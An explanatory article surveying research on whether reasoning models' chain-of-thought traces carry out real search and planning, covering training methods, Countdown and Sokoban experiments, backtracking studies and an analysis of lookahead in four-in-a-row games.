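# Whether long chain-of-thought reasoning implements planning and search

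## What counts as search, and what a reasoning trace is

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out long working before it gives an answer. This working is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Developers usually make a reasoning model by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, or by training a smaller model on text written by an existing reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first prominent reasoning model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, the first highly capable one whose full traces outsiders could read.

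Many reasoning traces look like a person's scratch work on a problem. The model writes out an approach, runs into trouble, writes "wait" or "alternatively", and resumes from an earlier point. The text may be carrying out a search, in which the options listed and rejected determine the answer. Or the model may have learned to write this way in training, while reaching its answer by other means. The difference bears on whether such a model, while working on a task, chooses what to do based on the outcomes it expects.

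Researchers disagree about whether long chain-of-thought reasoning implements planning and search. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one camp that thinks a system generating text piece by piece cannot explore systematically, as planning requires, and that cites benchmarks where models fail at multi-step plans. The opposing camp cites success in competitive programming, mathematics and strategy games. Both argue mainly from whether the answers are correct, which leaves open how the model reached them. Hardly anyone denies that reasoning traces help. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, agrees that they improve accuracy but adds that the text need not be faithful to what happens inside the model, and that one can often remove much of it.

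### How a model produces a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and runs the network again. The same network writes the reasoning trace and then the answer in this way, with no separate planning module and no hidden list of rejected options. The model carries information from one token to the next only in the text and in the activations (the numbers inside the network) computed from it.

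Reinforcement learning changes which traces are likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's own paper, describes the recipe for a preliminary model, R1-Zero. For each problem the model wrote 16 attempts. A program gave each attempt a reward for a correct final answer and for putting the working and the answer in the required format, and ignored what the working contained. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

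A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward of attempt i, and A_i sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that attempt. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and, ignoring format, earn 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The score applies to the whole attempt, so a line of essential arithmetic and an idle "hmm" get the same credit if they precede the same correct answer. We therefore cannot tell from the reward alone whether the search-like parts help produce the answer.

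During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. The training of the released R1 was more complicated. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) describe its stages, which include fine-tuning on roughly 600,000 filtered examples of reasoning and an earlier round on data that human annotators had partly corrected. They warn that the humanlike patterns in R1's traces may be due in large part to this curation.

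Distillation is the cheaper way to train a reasoning model. Developers take traces from a large reasoning model and train a smaller model to predict them token by token. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) notes that DeepSeek did this with Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. A distilled model learns to write "wait" by copying text that contains it. It may also learn what the word is for, but the training does not require that.

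### Why writing adds computation

One pass through a network uses a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many operations in parallel, but it needs the output of the layer below, so a chain of operations that depend on one another can only be about as long as the network is deep. Writing out steps lifts this limit, because the network can use the results it has already written as input when it produces each new token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that T written steps let a transformer (the standard architecture of language models) of fixed depth compute anything that a logic circuit with T gates can. They also trained small transformers on tasks that seem to need serial work, such as repeated squaring and composing a long series of permutations. The shallow networks failed at these tasks unless they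 wrote out steps, in which case a few layers were enough.

How much a chain of thought adds to a transformer's computational power depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length n. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that around log n steps barely help. With a number of steps proportional to n, and mild assumptions about the architecture, a transformer can recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can check. With polynomially many steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), the proofs typically have the transformer imitate a simple computer, using the written tokens to store that computer's current state and the contents of its memory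 tape.

So a trace can give a model extra processing time and a place to store intermediate results, and a long search needs both. But the theorems concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, and training may never find that setting. A small search might also fit inside a single pass, with no need for a written trace.

### The parts of a search

Search here means generating several candidate steps or solutions, evaluating them, and using the evaluations to decide which to pursue or choose. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026), the defining feature of search is that both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the process has found so far. A program that always performs the same operations in the same order does not search, no matter how many operations it performs.

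Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, break the process down into components that apply to most search algorithms. Five of them will do for reading traces:

- states, the positions a problem can be in;
- possible steps from one state to another;
- an evaluation of states, which includes a check for the goal;
- a record of what the search has already tried;
- a rule for choosing where to go next.

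Planning, a narrower notion than search, means choosing the current step by considering the later states it leads to and how well they serve a goal. Lookahead means considering states two or more steps ahead. Backtracking means returning to an earlier point, either after abandoning a line of reasoning or to reopen an old one.

A small puzzle with all of these parts is to reach 24 using the numbers 4, 6 and 8 once each, with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It is a simple case of Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues and many others use in experiments. A state is the set of numbers still available, which starts as {4, 6, 8}. A step combines two of them and puts the result back. With three pairs and four operations, there are 12 possible first steps, taking subtraction and division in one order only. Each leaves 4 possible second steps, which makes 48 paths.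 The same count for four numbers gives the 1,152 paths reported in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025).

Suppose a search for 24 from 4, 6 and 8 first tries 4 + 6 = 10. That leaves {10, 8}, and no operation on 10 and 8 gives 24, so the search returns to the start. It then tries 8 − 4 = 4, which leaves {4, 6}, and 4 × 6 = 24. The goal check must confirm that every number has been used, because starting with 4 × 6 = 24 reaches the target but leaves the 8 over. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) works through a similar Countdown search from 2, 3 and 5 with target 10, which begins with 2 × 5 = 10 and has to backtrack because the 3 is unused.

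How much a search backtracks depends on its evaluation. Gandhi and colleagues guided their search programs with two rough scores. One is the distance between the sum of the remaining numbers and the target. In the puzzle, that distance is 6 for {10, 8} and 14 for {4, 6}, so the score favours {10, 8}, which is a dead end. The other score measures how close the remaining numbers are to factors of the target. It favours {4, 6}, since both numbers divide 24 and 10 does not.

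Written as a trace, the search might read:

> I need 24 from 4, 6 and 8. Try 4 + 6 = 10, leaving 10 and 8. The sum is 18, the difference 2, the product 80, and division gives a fraction. Dead end. Wait, go back to the start. Alternatively, 8 − 4 = 4, leaving 4 and 6. Then 4 × 6 = 24. So (8 − 4) × 6.

Now a text with the same phrases and no search behind it:

> It should be (8 − 4) × 6. Wait, let me check. Try 4 + 6 = 10, leaving 10 and 8. The sum is 18. Dead end. Alternatively, 8 − 4 = 4, leaving 4 and 6. Then 4 × 6 = 24. So (8 − 4) × 6.

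The second text gives the answer in its opening sentence, so a reader can see that the dead end played no part in finding it. If that sentence were removed, and the network had already settled on (8 − 4) × 6 in its activations before writing anything, the remaining text would be close to the first trace. A reader could not tell the two apart, however carefully they read.

Real traces contain passages of both kinds. Marjanović and colleagues print R1's working on a problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. R1 reaches 3 within a few lines, then writes "wait", "hold on" and "alternatively", rereads the words "half that much", and gets 3 every time. Such checking may be worthwhile, but it is a poor example of exploring alternatives. On a harder problem, about seating eight people round a table, R1 finds the right answer, 720, and later reaches competing answers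 of 240 and 480 by other arguments. The robe pattern seems to be the more common one. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) counted the points in a trace where a model states an answer and could plausibly stop. Across several models and five sets of questions, traces had 8 such points on average, and about 87% of the time they all gave the same answer.

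### Readings of the same text

On the search reading, the trace carries out a search whose results determine the answer. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, give the fullest case for it. They start from what textbooks leave out. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose proof takes a few sentences and no specialised knowledge. Only a handful of more than 600 contestants solved it. Most tried standard tools, which led nowhere, and the opening move of the proof makes little sense to anyone who does not already know how it ends. Xiang and colleagues write the real process as

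q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, s_n, a)

where q is the question, the s's are the printed steps, a is the answer, and the z's are the exploratory thoughts that nobody prints. A model that learns only from printed solutions never sees the z's. Xiang and colleagues think that the long traces of o1 and R1 supply them, and they call the behaviour of these models "consistent with in-context search", which is a weaker claim than having observed the search at work.

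On the learned-style reading, search-like text is a pattern of writing that describes a search without carrying it out. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, stress that training rewards the answer and does not guarantee that the trace is correct. Models also learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they would produce "hmm" and "aha" whether or not the words served the same function for them as for people. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that the tokens raise accuracy, but deny that the steps lead to the answer in a way a reader can follow logically. Kambhampati compares traces to muttering that jogs the memory.

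Other positions fall between these. A model might search only shallowly, choosing among several immediate options while the longer lines of play in its trace have little influence. Chen and colleagues reach roughly this view of models playing four-in-a-row, a board game. Or the search might take place in the activations, with the written trace as an unreliable record of it. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) decoded the internal steps of a model that reasons without writing, and found that it explores candidates, commits to one and sometimes reverses that choice. The paper suggests that an unfaithful written trace may be a "lossy narration" of a similar process, but this is a conjecture, because the model it studied does not write out its reasoning.

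A model's written reasoning doesn't always match its decisions. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), a model playing on a three-by-three board of Xs and Os wrote that there were two Os and one empty square, when there were one O and six empty squares. Its move was still optimal. Either hidden search or a learned association between board patterns and good moves would explain this, and the paper favors the learned association.

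### Three tests

The structure test checks whether the text forms a search tree. *TsuGO* (2026), a study of Go problems about whether a group of stones lives or dies, converts each trace into a tree whose nodes are time-stamped proposed moves and verdicts (win, lose or undetermined). A jump back to a candidate the trace has already visited counts as backtracking. The test can identify a trace that only sounds exploratory, but it cannot show that the tree had any influence. Both of the 4-6-8 texts would pass it to some degree.

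Researchers can test whether a trace affects the answer by changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. Deleting the dead end from the 4-6-8 trace should not change the answer even if the search was real, because the successful branch doesn't depend on it. A better test is to insert a false evaluation, such as the claim that 10 and 8 do make 24. A model that relies on the written trace should then stop at that wrong branch, unless it notices the error, while a model that had its answer before writing the trace should still give (8 − 4) × 6.

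The remaining test is whether the method generalizes to unfamiliar problems. Nwadike and colleagues point out that a model that has seen 10,000 problems of one type may solve the next by something like muscle memory, without searching. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) trained five versions of a small model to follow links through a graph. A version that learned from correct written steps did well on familiar problems but poorly on unfamiliar ones, because it had learned shortcuts based on the graph's local structure. Two versions that reasoned in their activations, without writing, had learned a kind of forward search and coped with longer chains. Failure on new problems is only limited evidence that a model isn't searching, because a genuine search will also fail if its evaluation is bad or it has too little room to write.

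| Reading | Structure | Cause | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A tree with live alternatives | False evaluations change the answer | Holds, with longer traces on harder problems |
| Shallow search | A tree, perhaps a deep one | Only changes near the first step matter | Holds where a short look ahead is enough |
| Search in activations | A tree that may be inaccurate | Changes to the words matter little | Holds as far as the internal search reaches |
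| Learned style | Search phrases, with or without a tree | Losing the text may hurt, falsifying it should not | Fails once familiar patterns run out |

### Hidden traces

All three tests work best on the full trace, which outsiders do not have for the most prominent models. OpenAI has not published raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, and Quanta Magazine reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy. Users get summaries instead. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that a model had solved a well-known open problem in geometry, the chain of thought it released was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A summary can omit dead ends and make a search look like a straight derivation. Outsiders also cannot edit the original trace to see how the model's subsequent output changes.

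Researchers therefore work mostly with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and whose traces are complete. Chen and colleagues ran a tournament with 27 models but could analyse the traces of only 14. *TsuGO* includes closed models, but treats their summaries as distinct from full traces and does not compare the two by length. Many studies of activations use the distilled versions of R1, which are small and now old.

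The findings may not carry over even from one open model to another. Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasons much like R1, while OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, has a very different pattern. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all acknowledged that negative results, especially from smaller open models, may not hold for the newest products. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blamed one well-known set of failures, which Apple researchers reported in 2025, on a training quirk that he said is absent from GPT-5.5 and later models. Outsiders can rerun the puzzles on those models and score the answers, but they cannot see the raw traces to check how the models produced those answers.

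## How models learn to write backtracking and exploration

Models learn to write search-like text mainly by imitating written-out searches or through reinforcement learning on correct answers. Either method might teach a procedure in which each move depends on what earlier moves turned up, or only a habit of writing "wait" and "alternatively" where such words usually appear. DeepSeek used both methods to train R1, so their effects are hard to separate in that model. The clearest evidence comes from much smaller models that researchers trained to study this question, most of them on puzzles.

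### Training on written-out searches

Two projects from 2024, both older than o1, tried to teach models to search by showing them examples of searches. In Stream of Search, Gandhi and colleagues ran one of 12 search programs on each of 500,000 Countdown problems with four input numbers. The programs were variants of breadth-first search (which looks at the options on one level before going deeper) and depth-first search (which follows one line to its end and then backs up). They discarded branches that did badly on one of the two rough scores described earlier, and reached the target on only about 57% of the problems.

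The team then printed each run as text, including the dead ends. The text gives the current numbers and the target, an operation to try, the numbers that would remain, whether the result equals the target, and each return to an earlier point. It leaves out the scores, so it shows which branch the program explored next but not why. A model that learns to predict this text therefore has to develop some evaluation of its own.

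Gandhi and colleagues trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on these searches, and an identical model on clean solutions to all 500,000 problems. The search-trained model solved about 51% of new problems and the other about 26%, although the search-trained model had seen far fewer successful examples. Its traces were mostly coherent, with about two arithmetic errors each, and did not closely follow any one of the 12 programs. But the comparison favors the search-trained model, because a problem counted as solved if the correct path appeared anywhere in the trace. That model could try many candidates, while the other had a single attempt.

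The team then used a method called STaR. They had the model generate traces for the training problems, kept those that reached the target, and retrained the model on them. Three rounds added about 5 percentage points. A form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short traces added about 6.

Whether the improved models surpassed the search programs they had imitated depends on which problems one counts. The models solved about 36% of a sample of training problems that had gone unsolved when the team made the data. But only one of the 12 programs had been tried on each of those problems, and another might have solved it. In a sample of problems that none of the 12 could solve, the models solved about 4%. All these problems have solutions that an exhaustive search would find, but the programs missed them because they discarded the right branch early. So the models sometimes explored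 branches that all 12 programs would have discarded, although a search that departed from its rules at random would also occasionally solve such a problem.

The programs had to discard branches to keep the traces short enough for the model. According to *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), exhaustive searches produce more text than a model can take in, so Stream of Search used weaker but shorter searches. With five input numbers instead of four, a trace can run to 60,000 tokens, while the model could handle only 4,096.

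The other project, Searchformer, started from a stronger teacher. Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, used A-star, a standard path-finding algorithm, on mazes and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto docks and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A-star keeps a list of positions it has discovered but not yet explored. It always explores next the position n with the lowest value of

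f(n) = c(n) + h(n)

where c(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the steps still to go. Unlike Stream of Search, the training text includes these numbers. One trace, for a three-by-three maze, begins "create 0 2 c0 c3", which puts the square with coordinates (0, 2) on the list, at 0 steps from the start and an estimated 3 from the goal. The optimal route follows at the end.

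Models trained on these traces reproduced A-star's entire run, thousands of tokens long, without an error on more than 90% of mazes they had not seen. Nearly every token depends on the layout of the particular maze, so it seems unlikely that the models had learned only a style of writing. With a tenth of the training examples, they also did better than larger models trained on routes alone. The advantage was smaller in Sokoban, where a 45-million-parameter model trained on traces found an optimal solution to 90.8% of 200 test puzzles. Models trained only on solutions scored 86.8% at the same size and 92.2% with 757 million parameters.

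Lehnert and colleagues then tried to move the model beyond imitating A-star. They had trained it on a version of A-star that breaks ties at random, so it could write different traces for the same puzzle. They sampled 32 traces per training puzzle, kept the shortest if it ended in an optimal solution and was shorter than the original, and retrained the model. After three rounds, the model solved 93.7% of the test puzzles optimally, and on those its traces were on average 26.8% shorter than A-star's. It could not have solved puzzles that A-star can't, because A-star finds an optimal solution whenever one exists and time allows. The model's advantage was its shorter traces, though unlike A-star it isn't guaranteed to find the answer.

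### Backtracking against many direct attempts

Neither project tested whether backtracking was a good use of the extra computation. Instead of backtracking, a model can answer a problem many times, and a program can pick out a correct answer if there is one. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin and colleagues compared the two approaches on Countdown and hard Sudoku boards, using small models that they trained from scratch. The backtracking model learned from complete traces of a depth-first search and wrote one long trace at test time. The direct model learned from only the successful path in each trace and made many short attempts at test time.

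To compare them fairly, the researchers estimated the computation each one used. For N attempts of T tokens each, from a network with L layers, the cost is

N × L × (F·T + d·T(T + 1)/2)

Here F is the fixed amount of compute per token, d is the width of the network, and the second term arises because each token attends to all the tokens before it. One trace of 4,096 tokens contains as much text as sixteen attempts of 256 tokens, but its second term is about 16 times as large. A long search therefore needs a larger benefit to justify its compute than its length alone suggests.

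The direct model did better on Countdown at every budget, but the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the depth of the search. A Countdown problem with four numbers takes three steps, while a hard Sudoku has about 60 empty cells, and an early mistake can make all the later steps wrong. To test this explanation, they joined two Countdown problems end to end, which narrowed the direct model's lead and in some cases reversed it. They also filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku board, which shrank the backtracking model's lead at the larger of two model sizes but showed no clear trend at the smaller.

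Imitating depth-first search also limited the backtracking model. On Countdown, it tended to make many mistakes on the same problems as the depth-first search, and it solved much the same set. Increasing its size from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not help, because it was already close to the 57% that the depth-first search could solve. The direct model improved with size and usually needed fewer than ten attempts. The backtracking model does search, but it also visits dead ends because the search it learned from visited them.

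One variation suggests that some of the written search was unnecessary. The researchers removed the last step before each result from the training traces, so the model had to compute that step without writing it down. The original backtracking model had solved 102 of 200 test problems. The new one solved 124, though it failed 19 that the original had solved. Apparently, a model this small could compute one step ahead in its activations, and training it to write everything out had made it less likely to do so.

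Reinforcement learning changed the results on Countdown, the only game where Qin and colleagues tried it. They rewarded correct answers on the same problems the models had trained on. The backtracking model reached nearly 70% accuracy, well above the search it had learned from, and its mistakes became less like that search's. The direct model improved greatly on its first attempt, solving a little over 40% of the problems, but its attempts also became more alike, so extra attempts no longer helped much.

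The Countdown result still doesn't show that backtracking is the better method there, since reinforcement learning only brought the backtracking model roughly level with what the direct model had already achieved with many attempts. But the direct model's result depended on a program that identifies a correct answer among dozens of wrong ones. Using the model's most common answer instead reduced accuracy to about that of a single attempt. Many real tasks have no such checker, and on those tasks a model that could check its own candidates would have an advantage that this comparison doesn't measure.

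### Rewarding answers

The other route starts with a model already trained on ordinary text and rewards it for correct answers. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why this works for some models but barely for others. They gave two models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started out poor at the game, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

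The team's explanation rests on four behaviours that they looked for in the models' writing:

- verification, or checking a result;
- backtracking, which they define as explicitly dropping an approach that is not working;
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into intermediate targets;
- backward chaining, or working from the target back to the inputs.

Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four behaviors far more often than Llama. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters backtracked little. The researchers reason that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviors that appear in successful attempts, so a model that never backtracks is never rewarded for it.

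To test this, they changed Llama's starting behaviour before the reinforcement learning. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, then briefly trained Llama on them. With examples that included backtracking, Llama matched Qwen or did better. Two control sets left the reasoning empty or replaced it with filler of the same length. Llama stayed at around 30 to 35% with both, so extra length alone was not enough.

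More surprisingly, Llama did just as well after training on examples that displayed the right behaviours but all reached wrong answers as it did after training on correct ones. Llama therefore did not need correct solutions to copy, but it could have learned either a style or a search procedure. Failed attempts can teach a procedure because they still show how to search. Someone could learn to play Countdown by watching a player who tries sensible combinations, checks each total, goes back, and runs out of time. About 43% of the traces in Stream of Search also failed, and they still helped to teach that model a working procedure.

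After Llama had learned all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification, while the other two faded. If the search phrases were only decoration, it would be unclear why those that suit Countdown were kept. Qwen's writing also changed during training. At first it would state that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high. Later it tried one combination after another until it hit the target, without commenting on the failures. By a count of reflective phrases, Qwen was checking less at that stage, but it was still trying candidates and stopping when one worked, which fits the definition of search more closely than the use of any phrase does.

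Gandhi and colleagues had a language model classify the four behaviours from the text. The counts therefore measure how often Qwen or Llama wrote something that looks like backtracking, and they would miss a search that the model did not describe in its output.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, reach a similar conclusion about models that learn from long reasoning traces without reinforcement learning. They altered the demonstrations and found that the structure of the reasoning was critical, while the content of individual steps had minimal impact. Training on samples with wrong answers made little difference, as did removing keywords associated with reasoning.

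The keyword result is evidence against the simplest version of the learned-style reading, in which words like "wait" improve the model's answers by themselves. The content result is harder to interpret. A large pretrained model can presumably already do arithmetic and algebra, so the demonstrations may only need to show it when to check its work and when to change approach. A wrong multiplication would do little harm to that. Alternatively, the model may learn only the outward form of reasoning. Experiments that train on deliberately corrupted traces extend this result, and they belong with the case for learned style.

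### Whether "aha" moments predate reinforcement learning

DeepSeek's paper on R1 made the phrase "aha moment" famous. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero stopped partway through a solution to reconsider it, and DeepSeek presented such reflection as something the model had developed without being shown how. Sceptics think the behaviour was already present when that training began. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 2025 pilot study by Zichen Liu and others, *There May Not Be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*.

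The Qwen and Llama experiments partly support the sceptics, because Qwen wrote checks and reversals before it received any reward, while Llama seldom did and hardly acquired them over 250 training steps. Other researchers have since found directions associated with backtracking in the activations of models with no reasoning training. This tendency to reflect presumably comes from pretraining text, though text that shows it seems to be uncommon. Gandhi and colleagues found little backtracking or verification in 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical writing. They then trained Llama further on mathematical documents chosen for these behaviours and rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. The set had only 8.3 million tokens, which is tiny by the standards of pretraining, but with it Llama improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning. A matching set with little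 reflection did not have this effect.

This evidence doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning could produce backtracking in a model that almost never backtracks at first. The Llama model had 3 billion parameters and was trained briefly on one game. R1-Zero was much larger and trained for much longer, and a behaviour that appears once in thousands of attempts can still spread if training keeps rewarding it.

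The dispute also mixes up when words such as "wait" first appear with when they begin to help. The sceptics have good evidence that the words appear before reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning seems to make them more useful. The backtracking model of Qin and colleagues could already write reversals before it received any reward, and with reinforcement learning it still went from copying its teacher's search to using a better one.

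### Choosing a mode by its first word

The best evidence that models backtrack out of habit comes from models distilled from R1. DeepSeek trained them on a mixture of outputs from R1, which backtracks, and from its ordinary model DeepSeek-V3, which mostly does not. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) found that whether a distilled model backtracks can depend on the first word of its trace. When they kept the question the same but forced the trace to begin with "Okay" or "Alright", the models wrote long traces full of checks and reversals. When they forced it to begin with "To", the models tended to go straight to an answer. Across four sets of mathematics problems, the opening word or phrase changed accuracy by up to 20% and length by a factor of up to 5.8.

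The models were also bad at picking the mode that a question called for. One test used addition in unusual number bases, where a careless solver can slip into ordinary base-10 arithmetic. The models mostly reasoned straight through by default, and forcing an opening such as "Okay" raised performance by up to 60%. For 66 plus 50 in base 7, a distilled Llama model answered 116 by default. When its trace began with "Okay", it converted both numbers to base 10, added them, and converted the sum back. It then repeated the addition directly in base 7 and got the correct answer, 146, both ways.

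On simple factual questions, by contrast, the models tended to deliberate too long, which made their answers worse. A small distilled Qwen model named Athens as the capital of Greece when its response began with "The", but when the response began with "Okay", it started with Athens, switched between Athens and Thessaloniki several times, and settled on Thessaloniki.

In the base 7 example, the backtracking mode includes a second method that could have exposed an error in the first. The example about Greece has the same phrases but no useful search, since a model cannot work out a capital city by deliberating. In both traces, the trigger for backtracking has little to do with the problem, so the decision to start searching looks like a habit even where the search that follows is real. One limitation is that the researchers chose the first word, whereas in normal use the model picks it after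 reading the question. The poor match between mode and question in these tests suggests that the model picks badly, but the tests cover only small models and two narrow kinds of question.

Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to demonstrations that show a choice without the reason for it. In their task, two chains of variables branch off from a starting point, and the model has to compute the one that leads to the variable in the question. A model can find the correct branch by tracing back from that variable, but the training solutions simply began with the correct branch. Models trained on these solutions became very confident in their choice of branch, whether or not it was correct. Just reordering the definitions in the problem could change which branch they took. As training went on, their first attempts improved, but they became less likely to succeed at least once in many attempts.

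The researchers then added a line to each training solution that listed the variables the target depends on and named the branch to take. With this line, the smaller of their two models got 93% right on the first attempt and nearly 100% within two, and its success over many attempts no longer declined. The line is the result of a small backward search. The models learned a method for choosing a branch when the training text included this line, but relied on surface cues when it was missing. The same decline still appeared when the team used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers from a model first trained on solutions without the line.

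### What a model's training history can settle

A model that learned to search by imitation can still be searching. The models trained on A-star traces, for example, solved new mazes. Training on outcomes does not guarantee a search. It taught the direct model on Countdown to explore less, because repeating its best guess earned more reward.

Backtracking can also appear where there are no phrases to imitate. The model in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* writes no trace, yet in 32% of cases it settled on one answer for several steps and then switched to another. The answer it gave up was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question 72% of the time, against 25% by chance, which suggests that it was correcting a superficial first impression. The model was also 34% more accurate in cases with a reversal. The paper concludes that the reversals cause the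 higher accuracy, but a comparison between different questions cannot establish that, and only 52% of the reversals ended on the correct answer.

Training history is more useful for predicting where a search will go wrong. A model that copied a depth-first search will probably fail on the problems that search could not solve, and a distilled model may skip the search if its trace opens with the wrong word. Whether a particular "wait" has any effect depends instead on what the model does after writing it.

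## Whether models act on the moves they look ahead to

A model can write about moves far into the future without those moves affecting what it does next. Chen and colleagues tested for this by having models play four-in-a-row and comparing their written reasoning with the moves they then made. Players take turns placing pieces on a board with 4 rows and 9 columns, using any empty square, unlike in Connect Four, and the first to get four in a line wins. The researchers chose this game partly because it is probably rarer online than chess or Go, so models are less likely to play it from memory. Psychologists had also built a model of how people plan in it.

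### From traces to trees

A ply is a single move by one player. The position after the model's own move is at depth 1, the position after the opponent's reply is at depth 2, and so on. The depth of a search tree is the largest number of plies it reaches, and its breadth is the number of first moves the model considers.

The 14 models with readable traces produced 9,696 traces during the tournament. Most of these models were reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and a few were ordinary chat models. GPT-5 read each trace and listed every move that the model had explicitly considered. It had to leave out squares that the trace mentioned only to describe the board. For example, a trace might weigh a move at row 2, column 4, name two possible replies to it, and mention a move at row 0, column 3 without following it up. The tree of these moves has a breadth of 2 and a depth of 2.

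To check the method, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree matched the person's exactly in 75% of them, and half of the remaining trees differed by one move. GPT-5 found 97% of the moves at depth 1 but 84% of those at depth 4. It added about as many wrong moves as it missed, so it did not make the trees look shallower than they were.

### Breadth and depth

Models that wrote larger trees won more games. The clearest case is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which wrote larger trees and won more often at high reasoning effort than at medium. The weights were the same at both settings, so the extra reasoning must have caused the improvement.

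The trees were shallow, however, with an average maximum depth of 1.00 to 3.48 plies depending on the model (mean 1.78), so many traces never reached the opponent's reply. People playing the same game look an estimated 4 to 6 plies ahead. When the researchers considered breadth and depth together, breadth clearly predicted a model's win rate (p = 0.0025), but depth did not help to predict it (p = 0.82). This result can't rule out a modest benefit from depth, because there were only 14 models and their breadth and depth tended to rise together. But it makes sense for breadth to matter more in a game where overlooking one square can lose immediately.

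### Rules for choosing from a tree

The depth of a tree does not show whether it determines the model's move. Chen and colleagues therefore tested which rule for choosing from a tree best predicted each model's moves. All the rules use the same score h(s) for a board position s. The score weighs features such as each side's pairs and threes in a line and how close the pieces are to the centre, and the researchers fitted the weights to each model's choices. The rules differ in their backup, which is how they carry the scores of later positions back to the first move.

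The myopic rule looks only at the position right after each first move:

V(s) = h(s)

The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards. It assumes that the model will pick its best continuation and the opponent will pick the one that is worst for the model. This is the minimax rule of classical game programs:

V(s) = max V(s′) if the model is to move, or min V(s′) if the opponent is to move

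Here s′ ranges over the next positions in the tree. The discounted rule mixes a position's own score with the value of what follows:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ × (max or min of V(s′))

The weight γ ranges from 0 (the myopic rule) to 1 (the full-tree rule). A branch that has no continuation keeps its own score under every rule.

Suppose a model considers two moves, and two replies to each:

| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the replies | Myopic value | Full-tree value |
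|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −3 and 4 | 5 | −3 |
| B | 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 1 |

The myopic rule takes A, which looks better before the opponent replies. Minimax takes B, because the opponent would answer A with the reply worth −3. Under the discounted rule, A is worth 5(1 − γ) − 3γ = 5 − 8γ and B is worth 2(1 − γ) + γ = 2 − γ. These are equal when γ = 3/7, or about 0.43. The rule takes A when γ is smaller than this and B when it is larger.

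Since models don't always play the same move in the same position, the researchers made the probability of each move proportional to e raised to the move's value. In the example, the myopic rule would then give A a probability of about 95%, and the full-tree rule would give B a probability of about 98%.

### Which rule fits the models

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough usable data. The two rules make the same prediction whenever a tree stops at depth 1, so only turns where they differ can show which is better. In 1,236 turns only the myopic rule predicted the actual move, compared with 512 turns where only the full-tree rule did. The fitted value of γ was near zero for every model, far below the 3/7 at which the choice in the example switches from A to B.

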